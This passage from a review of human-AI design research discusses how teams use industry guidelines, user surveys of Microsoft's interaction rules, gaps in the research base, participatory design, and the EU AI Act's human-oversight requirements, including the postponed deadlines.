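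The interviewees' main criticism was that the Guidebook helped them improve a design they already had but gave little help in finding the right problem. One team had tried to predict when a search engine would finish loading its results, then learned that users cared only about the first three. Some interviewees said the Guidebook had helped them decide whether to use AI at all. Others never got the chance to consider that question, and one said that many projects arrived "pre-baked with machine learning". Only three of the 20 interviewees who weren't managers had helped collect the initial training data.

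The people who read design guidelines may therefore have little say over the problem or the target variable, which limits what even excellent guidelines could achieve. The interviews can't show how common this is. Yildirim and colleagues recruited people who already used the Guidebook, about half of them at Google, and reached no engineers or data scientists. Google also funded the study, and two of the researchers had helped develop industry guidelines.

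Guidelines could reach engineers through *requirements*, the written statements of what a system must do. In *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) sorted the guidelines from Google, Apple and Microsoft into six areas, such as user needs and data needs, and surveyed 29 professionals. Most agreed that requirements should cover every area. But most wrote requirements in Microsoft Office or UML, a standard set of software diagrams, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that neither is well suited to AI. It is hard, for example, to specify what a self-driving car should count as a pedestrian. The professionals' habits are probably more informative than their opinions, since agreeing with a list in a survey takes little effort.

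*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) describes how designers and AI engineers fill this gap by improvising rough representations that expose technical details, so that each side can see what the other is doing. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) presents a more formal approach, with 22 guidelines based on regulations and an interactive tool for applying them. The ten practitioners who helped shape the tool said they found it hard to picture how well their own systems matched the guidelines. Another 14 then tried it, but all 14 worked for the same company.

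### Whether users prefer products that follow them

*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) tested Microsoft's 18 rules on users, with a separate survey for each rule. (These are not the Li and colleagues who ran focus groups on chatbots.) Participants read descriptions of two fictional office products that were identical except that one followed the rule and the other broke it. Some participants read that both products worked well "most of the time", and others read that both "sometimes" worked well.

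Two surveys failed because many participants didn't notice the intended difference. In the other 16, 87 per cent of 1,043 participants preferred the product that followed the rule. This share was 98 per cent for explaining what the system did but only 61 per cent for showing relevant information. The latter survey compared acronym definitions tailored to the user's workplace with a standard list, and some people preferred the standard list because they worried about errors, privacy or missing a definition.

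One of the failed surveys tested the rule about making clear how well a system works, which is the rule closest to calibrated trust. One product offered "designs you might like" and the other "designs you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 couldn't tell the products apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Yet practitioners in the earlier test had accepted "we think you'll like" as a clear example of following this rule. Evidently, a design can satisfy reviewers without helping users understand how well the system works.

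People may also prefer things that don't help them. Almost everyone approved of explanations here, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. In the survey on social norms, 26 per cent of participants preferred a writing assistant that bluntly told them "You made a mistake". One of them thought it sounded more confident, "which makes me trust it more than I trust myself".

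Li and colleagues treated higher trust ratings as an improvement, whatever the product's quality. Following most of the rules changed ratings by about the same amount whether the product was described as working well most of the time or only sometimes. If so, following the rules could raise trust in a poor product as much as in a good one. But the two descriptions differed by only a few words, and each survey had fewer than 70 valid responses, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

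The averages also hide differences between users. *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the 16 surveys by five aspects of how people approach technology, such as whether they avoid risks, and reported 112 patterns that were not visible in the overall results. Some of these are probably due to chance, because so many comparisons were possible, but a guideline that suits most users may still suit cautious ones badly.

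### Whether outcomes improve

Nobody appears to have tested whether people do better with products from teams that follow one of these sets of guidelines than with products from similar teams that don't. Li and colleagues explain why even simpler tests are rare. Researchers usually evaluate design rules by redesigning a product and comparing the two versions, but redesigning an AI system is expensive, and a mock-up can't imitate the way a real system learns and makes mistakes. Even if the new version did better, researchers wouldn't know which of the 18 rules had helped.

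People's preferences are a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), people annotated videos both by hand and with an AI system's help. They performed better with the help, but afterwards preferred working by hand in several respects. Similarly, among designs that force people to think before accepting advice, people tend to dislike the ones that work best.

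Li and colleagues reply that earlier research has shown the individual rules to be effective. That claim is too strong for the rule on explanations, because explanations often fail to help people tell good advice from bad. The rules on timing and dismissal fit Penda's experience better, but Penda changed so much at once that its studies can't isolate the effects of better timing or easier dismissal.

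A large company could run the missing comparison by giving the guidelines and a workshop to a random half of its teams. It would have to decide what to measure, which several of the people Yildirim and colleagues interviewed found difficult. They mostly judged success by measures such as adoption and satisfaction. The share of wrong suggestions that users accept would better show whether the guidelines had improved reliance.

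### Whom the research covers

Guidelines can only be as general as the research behind them. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined 164 papers from four leading conferences. Of the 67 that gave a location for their research or participants, 47 covered North America and three covered Africa. Of the 103 that gave any information about participants, 59 reported gender and only three reported income. Readers can't tell how well this research represents poor people, even though decisions about welfare and bail mostly affect them.

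The papers also concentrate on a few values. Ninety-four dealt with governance, 71 with fairness and 41 with explanations, but only 19 with privacy and 10 with security. Tahaei and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary users may care more about privacy and safety than about fairness. Their search method may explain part of the imbalance, since they looked for papers that used terms such as "responsible AI", and researchers often present security work at other conferences.

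These gaps matter most for rules that depend on culture. Microsoft advises designers to match users' social norms. Everyone in Li and colleagues' surveys lived in the United States, yet they disagreed about whether bluntness was rude.

### Involving the people affected

One way to learn what people need is *participatory design*, which involves the people who will use a system or be affected by it in designing it. *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (Suresh, 2023) describes a project with activists who monitor gender-related killings of women. The team worked with them on software to detect relevant news articles. Positive training examples came from sources such as the activists' own databases, and the team added articles that came close to qualifying but didn't.

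The activists' participation affected the project's goal as well as its interface. Their records helped define what the model should look for, whereas CarCorp's data scientists had to settle for whatever credit scores they could get. Suresh doesn't compare the project with a similar one run without activists, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The activists were also unusually well placed to take part, because they already did the work and had their own data.

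Participation can be token if an organisation asks for opinions but keeps every important decision to itself. Amsterdam, for example, went ahead with its fraud pilot despite the objections of the welfare recipients' council. Consultation without a veto can still be worthwhile because it may reveal faults that a team can fix, but participants in Amsterdam had no power to make the one change they wanted.

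It can also be extractive if people give their time, knowledge and data and the organisation takes all the benefit. Suresh's project aimed for lasting partnerships and for tools that support the activists' own work, and the thesis credits the Sovereign Bodies Institute and the African American Policy Forum as collaborators. Those are reasonable safeguards, but a company that interviews gig workers to improve the software that schedules them would find it harder to show that the workers gained.

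Even sincere participation has limits. Tahaei and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether participatory methods can work for complex algorithmic systems. A researcher whom Yildirim and colleagues interviewed found that asking users where they wanted machine intelligence didn't work, and suggested finding out what was painful about their work instead. People affected by a system can often describe a problem better than anyone else, but they may need help to judge what a model could do about it.

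### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some design advice into law. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This is essentially the rule about bots that Microsoft dropped as too specific. The law firm Garrigues, in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, explains that these transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already generating text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to label the output as artificial.

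Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Under Article 13, providers must give the organisations that use these systems information about their accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires user organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

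These oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the regulation to 24 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Nobody can measure the duties' effects until they apply. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

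Another objection to Article 14 is that a person may have the duty to oversee a system without being able to do it. The doctors who reviewed the health-cost algorithm's choices had training, authority and the patients in front of them, but corrected very little of its bias. Knowing a system's faults may not be enough either. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people rated an adviser as unreliable, and most gave in to it anyway. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right that judging a model's advice takes much the same skill as doing the task, overseers will struggle most with models that outperform them.

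An overseer who misses subtle errors in individual cases can still be useful. Someone has to be able to stop a system that has obviously failed, and a person who has lost a benefit needs somebody to appeal to. But a regulator shouldn't assume that the overseer will catch subtle errors.

Article 14 uses the word "effectively", so regulators can ask for evidence that oversight works. An employer could add cases with known errors to an overseer's normal workload, then record how many errors the overseer catches and how many correct outputs they reject. If overseers miss most of the errors, the employer could give them more time, give them information the model lacks, or check the system's results across all cases instead of relying on someone to spot each mistake.
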